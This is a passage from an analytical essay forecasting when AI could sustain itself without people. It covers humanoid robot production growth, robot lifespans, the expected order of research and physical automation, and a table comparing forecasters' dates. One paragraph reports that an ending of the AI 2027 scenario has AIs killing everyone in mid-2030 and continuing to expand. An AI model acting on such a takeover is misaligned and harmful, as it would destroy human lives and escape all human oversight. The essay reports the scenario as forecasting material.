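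Todd guesses that superintelligence could make the expansion two to ten times faster than anything in history. A commenter on the forum version of his post, *How quickly could robots scale up*, guesses that humanoid output would reach a billion a year within about a year of superintelligence. To reach that from the late-2026 rate, output would have to double about every 26 days. Even the factories built fastest today take six months, so this would require new ways of building factories as well as better management.

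### How many robots would be enough

In Cotra and Lee's interview, Cotra says that an AI civilisation of reasonable size would need "millions of bodies". Lee, who has a much larger number in mind, expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a prototype with all the abilities of a human body to 100 million or a billion cheap, easily repaired robots.

The table gives the years needed to make each total at each growth rate, starting from 200,000 humanoids a year and ignoring those that wear out. Tenfold growth in three years matches the range Epoch AI calls clearly achievable, and 35-fold growth matches the range it calls plausible. Epoch AI's estimates stop after three years, so the longer times are extrapolations.

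| Robots needed | Output grows 50% a year | Output grows tenfold every three years | Output grows 35-fold every three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2.7 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| 10 million | 7.5 | 4.8 | 3.5 |
| 100 million | 13.1 | 7.8 | 5.4 |
| 1 billion | 18.8 | 10.8 | 7.3 |

Lee's estimate of 10 to 20 years fits the column for 50% annual growth. Todd says many large companies have sustained 30% a year, so Lee's estimate is not especially pessimistic about manufacturing. It is longer than Epoch AI's partly because his target is many more robots, and partly because he counts from a prototype, while Epoch AI counts from an industry that already makes 200,000 robots a year.

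If an AI-run society needed ten million human workers, the low end of Lee's guess of tens of millions, and all of them did physical work, 2.5 million robots could replace them at Binder's rate of four full-time employees per robot. If the robots worked at half the speed of a person, as some factory humanoids do now, it would take five million. The number would be higher if thousands of remote mines and power lines each needed its own robot nearby.

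Many of the robots also need not be humanoid. Better AI could put the millions of existing industrial robot arms to new uses without waiting for a new factory. Toyota alone may need about 400,000 robots from 2028, most of them conventional machines, according to La Opinión's *Toyota planea sumar 400,000 robots a sus fábricas desde 2028* (2026). That total is about 70% of the number of robot arms made worldwide in 2025. Counting only humanoids therefore exaggerates the delay for new factories, though less so for repairs at old plants, where a fixed arm is little use.

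Cotra asked Lee whether it would be right to extrapolate if everyone agreed that the robots were good enough and output was doubling every year. Lee agreed that costs and output become quite predictable once mass production starts, but said repairs would still be a problem.

How long robots last can matter as much as how fast output grows. If output grows tenfold every three years and each robot lasts three years, about 90% of all the robots ever made are still working, so wear adds less than two months to the times in the table. If each lasts one year, wear adds about ten months. If each lasted only a week and nobody could repair it, fewer than 2% would be working at any time, and every milestone that depends on the number of robots would come about five and a half years later.

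## When forecasters expect physical automation, and in what order

Robots take years to manufacture, so AI could be doing all of its own research while people still run the mines and factories. Forecasters who have considered both mostly expect AI to take over research first. Their estimates of how much later it will take over physical production range from a few years to several decades.

### Why AI research should come first

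Forethought expects AI to take over software research first, then chip design, and finally chip production, including the mines and factories. An AI company already has most of what it needs to automate its own researchers. It can see how they work, generate the training data itself and act without another firm's permission. Chip engineers mostly work elsewhere and pass much of their knowledge from master to apprentice, so an AI company has less to train on. Their work is also more varied, and checking it often requires a physical experiment. Chip production also requires many kinds of physical work, and robotics has progressed relatively slowly compared with other areas of AI.

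Companies that want faster AI progress also have more reason to automate software work first, because it has the shortest delays and so brings results soonest.

Davidson and Hadshar give similar reasons for physical industry as a whole. Office work leaves documents, meeting notes and perhaps screen recordings, whereas data on physical tasks is expensive to gather. They also think robots improve more slowly than AI. Computing per dollar doubles about every two years and the efficiency of AI algorithms doubles every year or less, but they guess that the efficiency of robot technology doubles every one to four years. Over six years, chips and algorithms together would improve about 500-fold, and robots between threefold and 64-fold.

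The lack of training data is a stronger reason to expect slow progress in robotics than the variety of physical tasks. Language models learned many different tasks from the same training, and robots might learn just as broadly, but developers have nothing comparable to the internet's text to train them on.

These forecasts are about the last tasks to be automated in each field, since machines already do much physical work. Forethought expects full automation, with no one needed on site, to come late.

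### What could shorten the gap or change the order

In their interview, Cotra and Lee discuss a route to self-sufficient AI that needs few ordinary robots. A superintelligent AI in a datacenter would direct people and robots in biology laboratories until they produced tiny machines that copy themselves. Cotra finds it hard to give this route a very low probability. Lee agrees that a smart enough AI would probably find a way, but thinks it might take decades.

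Forecasters disagree about how quickly an AI far more intelligent than any person could discover radically new technology. Bacteria show that very small things can copy themselves from common materials, but not that anyone could design a useful version within a few years. Davidson and Hadshar think AI might develop advanced nanotechnology before an industrial explosion, which would make the explosion faster. They also warn that some technologies might not advance quickly until the explosion has begun, because researchers would lack the physical infrastructure for experiments.

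The laboratory route would shorten the wait after automated research without changing the order. It would also make some physical milestones useless as warnings, because AI could become self-sufficient before any robot had wired a datacenter.

Robotics could also advance separately from the automation of AI research. Companies are already training robots, and Cotra says her forecast assumes these companies will automate software and physical work in parallel. If AI were slow to learn one essential research skill, such as judging which experiments are worth running, robots might build and operate datacenters while people still led AI research. Self-sufficient AI could not arrive before AI can do research without people, even if slowly, because under Cotra's definition the AIs must be able to discover new science when materials run short.

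Physical automation could come after automated research but before superintelligence. Forethought estimates a 50% chance that the software loop alone is strong enough to make AI progress accelerate. Adding automated chip design raises the chance to about 75%, and adding automated chip production raises it to about 90%. The difference between these last two estimates implies about a 15% chance that progress accelerates only after machines also make the chips. Forethought calls the figures very rough, and they leave out human obstacles such as regulation and conflict.

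In Forethought's "gradual" scenario, software and chip design are not enough to speed up AI progress. Progress starts at about its 2020 to 2024 pace and accelerates as machines build more fabs, so superintelligence would probably arrive after much of the AI production stack had been automated. In its "bumpy" scenario, a burst of software progress equivalent to about a thousandfold increase in computing slows down, and chips drive later growth. The order of superintelligence and automation would then depend on whether the burst was enough to reach superintelligence.

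Evidence from late 2026 favours forecasts in which software is automated before physical work. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) now thinks it much more likely that AI will soon take over AI research, and moderately more likely that an intelligence explosion will follow. If he is right, the gradual scenario is less likely than it was, and physical automation is more likely to come after superintelligence.

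### Dates for research and remote work

The report that changed Davidson's mind came out on 5 November 2026, after four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), they concluded that AI development there, measured by scores on well-specified tests, was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI.

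Five days later, the AI Futures Project brought its forecasts forward. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) write that METR would not be surprised by any speed-up from 1.3x to 3x, and they estimate that AI itself accounts for a speed-up of 1.7x. Less than three months earlier, the chance of an AI speed-up that large by November was less than 4% even in the group's most aggressive model.

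The forecasters' main milestone is the superhuman AI researcher. It arrives when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. This is a strict form of parity, because it compares the AIs with better researchers than any one company has. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who founded the group, gave this milestone a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. All the forecasters now think it will probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

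Their simple extrapolations date the AI researcher to between July 2027 and mid-2028. Among the runs of their full model that match METR's estimate, the median is February 2027. The agreement is weaker support than it looks, because METR's estimate and at least one other input come from the same company.

Cotra (2026) draws a similar conclusion from METR's report, though she works at METR and did not see the unredacted version. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, she writes that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, is more cautious in *Quickly, There's No Time*. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%, and says he would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, even without a slowdown.

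Most forecasts made before the report give later dates. In June 2026 Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten gave a 25% chance that AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. One of his reasons for later dates is a worldwide shortage of computing power around 2028, in which case slow physical production would delay a cognitive milestone.

Ege Erdil, who argued for multi-decade timelines at Epoch AI in 2025, put his median for full automation of remote work about 20 years away. He noted that most people would call this aggressive. He contrasted it with two other views. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thought AI might surpass almost all humans at almost everything in two to three years, and the economist William Nordhaus thought transformative AI might be more than 100 years away.

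### Dates that include physical work

Far fewer people have forecast dates for physical milestones. In January 2026 Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence that self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. She explained that if a plague killed everyone in early 2036, the AIs could probably keep living and growing for centuries. In the interview she called this a 50% forecast, so her median is about 2036.

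Lee gives self-sufficient AI less than a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years and a 10% to 20% chance of never arriving. His median is 50 years, or about 2076. He says he bases these dates on a strong intuition from writing about self-driving cars and delivery robots, which spread more slowly than he expected.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, implies a much earlier date for self-sufficient AI. According to Astral Codex Ten's summary, *Introducing AI 2027*, AI passes human level in mid-2027 and reaches superintelligence by early 2028. In one of the scenario's two endings, a large robot economy follows, and in mid-2030 the AIs kill everyone and continue to expand, so they would have to be self-sufficient by then. That date comes from a single scenario and is not a median forecast.

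The group's later scenario, Plan A (also known as AI 2040), runs year by year to 2040, but its dates are not forecasts. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) calls the scenario a wish list that describes what would happen if the United States made only good choices, including an agreement with China to regulate AI jointly.

### What the surveys ask

Surveys of larger groups tend to give later dates, but their definitions differ. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts in April and May 2026, defining AGI as AI that is better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert's date was 2050, assuming AGI arrives before 2100. The panel's median estimate of the chance that it will was 80%, so an unconditional date would be later. The definition leaves out miners and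 electricians, so AI could meet it while people still did nearly all the physical work in the stack.

The research group AI Impacts included physical work in its 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024). The combined forecast was a 50% chance by 2047 of "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The forecast for full automation of labour, when machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, was a 50% chance by 2116.

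The survey's dates for automating all tasks and all occupations are 69 years apart, even though an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, and machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation. The survey asked about full automation of labour only after questions about particular occupations, which may have made respondents think about what is hard in a real job. Only the question about tasks told them to assume that science continues without major disruption. Neither difference seems enough to explain the gap. The 50% date for full automation of labour had also moved from 2164 to 2116 in the year since the previous survey.

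If wording can change the date this much, neither figure reliably indicates when machines will run production. Both questions were also about feasibility, with instructions to ignore adoption, while Cotra's milestone requires the robots to be in place.

The table puts the forecasts side by side.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Physical work included? | Date or probability | Condition | Stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
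| Cotra | Self-sufficient AI | Yes | Possible by early 2031; 50% by about 2036 | None stated | January 2026 |
| Lee | Self-sufficient AI | Yes | Under 10% within 20 years; median 50 years; 10–20% never | None stated | 2026 |
| *AI 2027* | AIs survive without people | Yes | By mid-2030 | One ending of a scenario | April 2025 |
| AI Impacts survey | Machines better and cheaper at every task | Yes | 50% by 2047 | Science continues without major disruption | 2023 |
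| AI Impacts survey | Machines better and cheaper in every occupation | Yes | 50% by 2116 | None stated | 2023 |
| Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI researcher | No | 50% before 2029 | As fast as is technically feasible | August 2026 |
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | No | Probably in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown | November 2026 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI can automate all white-collar work | No | 35–65% before 2028 | As above | November 2026 |
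| Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI researcher | No | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | None stated | November 2026 |
| Alexander | AI can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | No | 50% by 2034 | None stated | June 2026 |
| Erdil | Full automation of remote work | No | Median about 20 years | None stated | 2025 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AGI | Hardly | Median 2050 | It happens before 2100 | April–May 2026 |

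### The gap within each forecast

The gap between research automation and physical automation in one person's forecasts is a better measure of how much time physical work adds than a comparison between forecasters. The gap between Cotra's date for self-sufficiency and Erdil's date for remote work, for example, would also reflect their different views of AI.

In April 2026, Cotra expected AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years. She wrote in *Planned Obsolescence* that it could reach parity a couple of years later, and that supremacy would follow within another year. That puts parity around 2030 and supremacy around 2031, about five or six years before her median for self-sufficiency. In *AI 2027*, self-sufficiency comes at most two and a half years after superintelligence.

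Lee's forecast implies a much longer gap. His median for self-sufficiency is 50 years, though he would not be surprised if AI had the cognitive abilities for it within ten years. The 40-year difference is only a rough estimate of the gap, because the ten-year figure is not a median.

Even with two proper medians, subtracting one from the other doesn't give the median gap. Suppose a forecaster thinks three futures are equally likely.

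| Future | AI takes over research | Machines take over physical production | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research breakthrough | 2027 | 2037 | 10 years |
| Steady progress | 2030 | 2032 | 2 years |
| Long delay in research | 2045 | 2047 | 2 years |
| Median | 2030 | 2037 | 2 years |

The median dates for automated research and automated production are seven years apart, but the median gap between the two is only two years. The median research date comes from the steady future and the median production date from the breakthrough. The example is invented, but the pattern is realistic, because robots would have more time to improve if automated research came late.

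Averages don't have this problem, since the difference between the average dates is the average gap (4.7 years here). But a forecaster who sees any chance that a milestone will never be reached, as Lee does, has no average date for it.

Asking forecasters directly for the gap between AI taking over its own research and self-sufficient AI would be better. Alexander does this for office work with his forecast of the diffusion gap. A similar question for physical work might be, "If AI takes over its own research in 2028, when will self-sufficient AI exist?" Repeating the question with 2035 and 2045 in place of 2028 would show whether the forecaster expects robots to catch up in the meantime.

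Another problem is that the forecasts were made at different times. Cotra made her forecast of self-sufficiency in 2036 before METR's report came out. If she now expected AI to take over research in 2027 but kept the 2036 date, the gap between the two would grow to nine years. But she argues that better AI would learn physical skills quickly, so the self-sufficiency date should also move earlier, though by less than the research date if factories still take as long to make the robots.

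### Four inputs behind the dates

Most of the disagreement is about when AI will take over research, how much that will speed up progress, how soon the resulting AI will be able to operate robots well, how long it will take to make enough robots, and how quickly companies and governments will let them do the work.

This estimate assumes that AI takes over research at the end of 2027 and that its help makes robots good enough two years later. Factories then start from 200,000 humanoids a year and increase output tenfold every three years, a rate within the range that Epoch AI considers clearly achievable. They have made ten million after 4.8 years, and putting the robots to work takes two more years. The result is late 2036, close to Cotra's median. The other rows change one assumption at a time to show how much each matters.

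| Assumption changed | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Late 2036 |
| AI takes over research at the end of 2045 | Late 2054 |
| Robots take 15 years to become good enough | Late 2049 |
| Robot output grows by only 50% a year | Mid-2039 |
| The stack needs 100 million robots | Late 2039 |
| The stack needs 100 million robots and output grows by only 50% a year | Early 2045 |
| Putting the robots to work takes ten years | Late 2044 |

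All these delays are illustrative. The stages would overlap, since companies would install the first robots while factories made the rest, and with a later start, the industry would probably already be making more than 200,000 robots a year. The pattern still suggests that manufacturing explains less of the disagreement than research and robot skill do. If output keeps growing tenfold every three years, even a tenfold change in the number of robots shifts the timeline by only three years.

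The evidence on how much AI speeds up research is contested. Anthropic redacted the most important data from METR's report, and Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who agreed with many of the conclusions, said the exact speedup was hard to determine. Cotra herself called for far more and better evidence. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks overstate AI's abilities because they need tasks that a computer can grade. Data from inside OpenAI and Google shows AI handling much shorter tasks in messy real work than on benchmarks. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI could complete with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than *AI 2027* or extrapolations of METR's chart predicted.

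METR and Naam could both be right, because AI might greatly speed up progress on well-specified tests while helping less with open-ended research. Designing a durable robot hand or finding out why a gearbox wears is closer to open-ended research, so even if METR's estimate is correct, robotics may not also be going twice as fast.

If Cotra is right that AI will learn physical trades from very little data once it has automated its own research, the scarcity of that data matters less. Lee's main doubts are about robots' bodies, so faster learning would not change his forecast much unless AI also designed tougher robots. He sees the dates for AI researchers and for self-sufficiency as only loosely connected, and he could accept the AI Futures Project's new forecast without moving his own median by many years.

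They also disagree about the number of robots. Lee's much larger target is enough to explain a decade of difference, but not four.

The willingness to deploy robots is the hardest input to forecast from trends, because a single decision could change it. Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, but in the same post they call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. If that happened, their dates would no longer apply. A pause on training new models would delay automated research and everything that depends on it, while a law requiring people to be on site at power plants would delay only physical milestones, widening the gap between them and automated research.

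Evidence on deployment so far fits Cotra's expectations for AI companies better than those for the rest of the stack. Anthropic has put its models to work on its own research so quickly that, according to Cotra, it told investors it "may imminently meet" its threshold for AI having dramatically accelerated progress. Its safety policy defines that threshold as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly causing the increase. By contrast, factories and warehouses were still using humanoid robots as proofs of concept in late 2026.

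### What would change Cotra's and Lee's minds

Collier asked Cotra and Lee what they would expect to see within two to three years if self-sufficient AI were on track to arrive within ten. They largely agreed on what to watch for, although their median forecasts are 40 years apart.

Cotra wants a graph of how robotic hands improve over time. If nobody knows how to build a better hand at any price, her route through ordinary robots would take longer. She also expects general-purpose robot software, such as Google DeepMind's, to improve meaningfully within a couple of years, and would forecast later dates if it stagnated.

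It has not stagnated, judging by the gains DeepMind reported for its November 2026 model. But those results measure the hand, software and task together, so they don't provide the graph Cotra wanted.

Lee will watch the number of humanoids, what they can do, and especially their cost and how easily people can repair them. He thinks humanoids matter more than other robots. If robotics advances quickly but factories make few humanoids, he will conclude that specialised machines probably still need people beside them. If humanoids replace a growing share of workers without changes to the workplace, he could see that share reaching 100% after a decade or so. He says a rapid rise in the number of humanoids would be a sign that he is wrong, whether or not they are very good.

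Taken literally, Lee's sign may already have appeared, since humanoid output is on course to more than triple in 2026. But he presumably meant robots that customers buy for their labour, and few of these humanoids went to factories or warehouses. Epoch AI still counts the trend as some evidence, because humanoids are scaling up faster than many products did at a similar stage. The number of humanoids doing paid industrial work would be a better indicator for Lee's purpose than total shipments.

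There is less evidence on cost and repairs. The falling price of four-legged robots is weak evidence of what a humanoid with working hands will cost, and even the longest factory trials have been too short to show how long one would last. A buyer would learn more from two years of repair costs for a hundred robots than from another demonstration.

Cotra's remaining indicator is the share of the stack that people still run. If her dates are right, robots of some kind should take over more of its tasks within the next few years. If they don't, she will conclude that progress is slower than she forecast. She would also like to track how many people could die without affecting the AIs. Lee thinks the share could mislead, since he expects many employers to keep a person alongside the machines. A fall from 50% human work to 5% would fit both forecasts, and only the last few percent would distinguish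 them.

Nobody has published the map of the stack that Cotra asked for, so as of 2026 there is no baseline for measuring a fall in the number of people working in it. Forecasters can still update on the other indicators in the meantime, but those track robots in general. A rise in humanoid sales to theme parks, for example, would not change the number of people working in mines and fabs.
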